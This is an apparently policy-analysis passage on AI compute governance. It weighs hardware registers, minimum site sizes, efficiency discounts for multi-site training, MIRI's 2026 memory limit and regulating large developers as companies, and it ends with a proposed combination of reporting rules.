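A 100-day run of 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation needs about 29,000 H100s. If a network of 100 sites is already too inefficient or too hard to hide, the minimum size for each site should be about 290 H100s. It would be about 29 for a run of 10^25 operations and about 1,450 for 5 × 10^26. These calculations are illustrative, and the figure of 100 sites is a judgement. The right number could change quickly, because the compute lost with about that many replicas varies widely between training methods.

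A minimum site size does less damage if it applies only to the list of sites and not to the company's total. A company that owns 50,000 H100s at 500 small sites would still report all 50,000 but would not have to give 500 addresses. Companies should know their totals from their purchase records and rental contracts. Such a rule would leave out only companies whose total is small.

### Whether distant chips should count for less

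Fifteen sites that seldom synchronise train less efficiently than one site with the same total number of chips. A regulator might therefore want to count distant capacity at less than its full value. Engineers already make a related calculation. *PowerScale* (2026) describes a system for training across sites with varying power supplies. The system scores each site on the computing power it contributes relative to the communication it adds.

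In the 15-site example, the total would exceed the threshold even after a discount for lost efficiency. Epoch AI's rough trend implies that 15 replicas need about 1.7 times as much compute as one, which would reduce the total from 14.55 × 10^20 to about 8.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Rahman's simulator, which assumes much smaller sites and slower links, gives an efficiency of 0.80 for two sites, 0.60 for seven and 0.37 for 34. Even at 0.37, the total would be more than five times the threshold.

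A discount would matter only when combined capacity is near the threshold. For example, four sites of 0.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s each have a combined capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. A discount based on Epoch AI's trend would lower this to about 0.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is below the threshold, so the developer would not have to report.

The correct discount depends on how the sites train, which the regulator may not know. Rahman's simulator gives a loss of 20% for two sites, while Google's experiments found no loss with two replicas once models reached a few billion parameters. Sites that synchronise at every step over fast fibre lose very little, however many there are. The discount could also change during a run, because a site's contribution depends on how much power it has. *PowerScale* describes how a good grouping of sites can become a poor one when power budgets shift.

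Developers would also have a reason to understate how efficient their methods are. Counting all capacity in full is simpler, and run thresholds already count operations this way. If that covers too many harmless networks, the regulator can raise the threshold.

### The 2026 memory limit

MIRI has made one change to its draft treaty in response to distributed training, but the change does not add sites together. In April 2026, MIRI announced that a covered chip cluster would include any set of chips with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s. The original limit on computing speed remains, and a cluster is covered if it exceeds either limit.

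Some chips have far more memory than an H100 relative to their speed. A site could stay below 16 H100-equivalents and still hold more than three times as much memory as 16 H100s, which would let it train a larger model without splitting it between sites. According to Rahman's paper, the new memory limit reduces the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer must then either train a smaller model on too much text or divide a larger one between sites, and both waste compute.

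Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 operations would need five times as many sites and cost roughly 50% more. The network in his main results, with 34 sites and a cost of $31 million, would grow to about 170 sites and $46 million. In its blog post, MIRI also says that five times as many sites would be needed, but claims that the cost of secretly training "frontier-scale" models "nearly doubles". The two cost estimates may refer to runs of different sizes, and neither comes from an experiment.

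The limit would mainly affect runs between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. In Rahman's table, the cheapest networks for those two sizes already use sites with exactly 1,280 GB each, so the amendment would not raise their cost. The paper is also inconsistent, stating at one point that only clusters with at least 4,000 GB would have to register.

MIRI's post says that the amendment closes the loophole for distributed training. Rahman's paper describes it more cautiously as a way to make evasion more expensive and easier to detect. That description is better because a memory limit forces each hidden site to be smaller but does not help an inspector who has found one site to connect it with the others. The treaty already had the run rule for that purpose, and the amendment did not change the rule's wording.

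### Regulating developers instead of hardware

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that the spread of multi-site training is a reason to rely less on compute thresholds in general. He was writing after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI models, in September 2024. As computing power gets cheaper, he says, a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers, but raising it would miss smaller models that have become just as capable through better methods. He thinks splitting a run across sites makes the problem worse, because evaders can use the threshold for checking a data centre's customers to work out exactly how small to make each part.

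Ball was unsure whether a run could combine different types of chip, or data centres that belong to different companies. Later runs and experiments have done both, though not at frontier scale. He wasn't very worried that OpenAI or other leading companies would hide their runs, but was more concerned about other actors.

His point about splitting is strongest against thresholds set separately for each facility or cloud company, since a threshold on a training run's total compute still covers a run split across sites. The developer rule would remove much of the advantage of splitting for companies that comply.

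In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball noted that some laws apply based on a company's size, such as Dodd-Frank, the American banking reform of 2010. His later paper with Ramakrishnan develops this into a proposal to regulate large AI developers as companies. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They leave the amount open and suggest that a law could instead count only spending on compute.

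Ball and Ramakrishnan give several reasons for preferring this to a threshold on each model:

- Training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini was better at mathematics and coding than many larger models, but was almost certainly below 10^26 operations.
- Companies at the frontier change less quickly than their models, so lawmakers would need to update the trigger less often.
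- Some dangers have little to do with any particular model. A developer might fail to protect an important research secret, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

They compare AI developers with banks, whose products change constantly and whose safety depends on how the whole company operates. By contrast, what a drug maker does after a medicine leaves the factory does not usually make that medicine more dangerous.

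For a developer with many sites, a trigger based on compute spending is very similar to the developer rule, but uses dollars instead of FLOP/s. It counts both owned and rented hardware, however far apart the sites are. A trigger limited to research and development would exclude the cost of serving users, but companies would have to divide spending on shared hardware between the two uses. One weakness of a dollar threshold is that chips get cheaper, so $1 billion buys more computing each year.

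Lawmakers have already moved some way in this direction. According to the policy group ARI (2026), three American states have laws on frontier safety frameworks, the plans in which developers explain how they manage serious risks. Such duties can apply to a developer even when the size of a model triggers them. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a similar rule as a possible intermediate step, under which a company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations would have duties covering all its risky activities.

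The main weakness of regulating only large companies is that smaller ones may eventually build dangerous systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer. Rahman's hidden network for 10^25 operations would need $31 million of hardware, so its owner could exceed the EU's threshold for a model while spending a small fraction of the $1 billion trigger.

### What a register adds to developers' reports

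Most defenders of compute thresholds have run thresholds in mind. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls them the best available tool for limiting the burden of AI regulation, and Heim and Koessler see them as a way to choose which models to examine more closely. Neither argument requires a register of hardware. The case for a register is that governments need some way to check what developers report, whether the legal trigger is the size of a run or of a company. For this reason, Rahman recommends that rules for models come with registration of large clusters.

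A register can provide an upper limit:

largest possible run = registered capacity × utilisation × time

If a developer has 2,000 H100s and no access to others, it can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, so it is easy to believe its statement that it has trained nothing above 10^26. For a company as large as OpenAI, the register shows only that a run above that size was possible, so the regulator has to rely on other records.

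The executive order's threshold was too high for this kind of check. To rule out an unreported run of 10^26 operations within a year, the threshold for a company's total capacity would have to be about 8,000 H100s, or half that if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers. At Rahman's prices, 8,000 H100s cost about $400 million, so the rule would still leave out most businesses. For 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 800 H100s, which cost about $40 million.

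A register also helps a regulator notice companies that nobody recognises as AI developers. A law based on research spending depends on a company admitting that it does that research. If an unknown company registers 20,000 AI chips, or a cloud company names it as a large customer, the regulator has a reason to ask what the chips are for.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of training compute can also support a register. They argue that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the computing power used to run it, as well as to train it. If so, counting hardware that serves users is less of a mistake than it first appears, because that hardware contributes to the system's abilities.

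### A possible combination

Combining the rules could cover most of the gaps. None of the works discussed here proposes the following arrangement, which is an inference from the comparison above:

1. Owners and developers each report their total AI computing capacity in advance, once it passes about 8,000 H100-equivalents. They count all of it in full, including rented chips and chips that serve users.
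2. They list each site above a minimum of a few hundred H100s, with its fast links to other sites. Owners name their largest customers, and developers name their suppliers.
3. The organiser of a large training run reports it before it starts, and the law treats all the hardware working on the run as one cluster. Anyone who contributes a listed site must say who is organising the run.

If one company owned the 15 sites, it would report them all. If a developer rented them, its report of 14.55 × 10^20 FLOP/s should match the total that the five cloud companies say they supply, so a missing report would be noticeable. If 15 independent parties contributed the sites, each would have to register as an owner, because each site's 97,000 H100s are well above the threshold of 8,000, and each would have to name the organiser.

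The reports would cost most companies little, but they would give the regulator a lot of commercially sensitive information about who rents what from whom. The figures of 8,000 and a few hundred H100s suit a run threshold of 10^26 operations. For a threshold of 10^25, both would need to be about ten times lower.

The arrangement would do almost nothing about very small networks. If 15 parties had 15 H100s each, their combined 225 chips would be far below the reporting threshold. At 40% utilisation, they could still reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about four and a half months, ignoring any loss from splitting the run. Only the run rule would apply to them, and enforcing it would depend on one of the 15 reporting the project or an investigator finding it.
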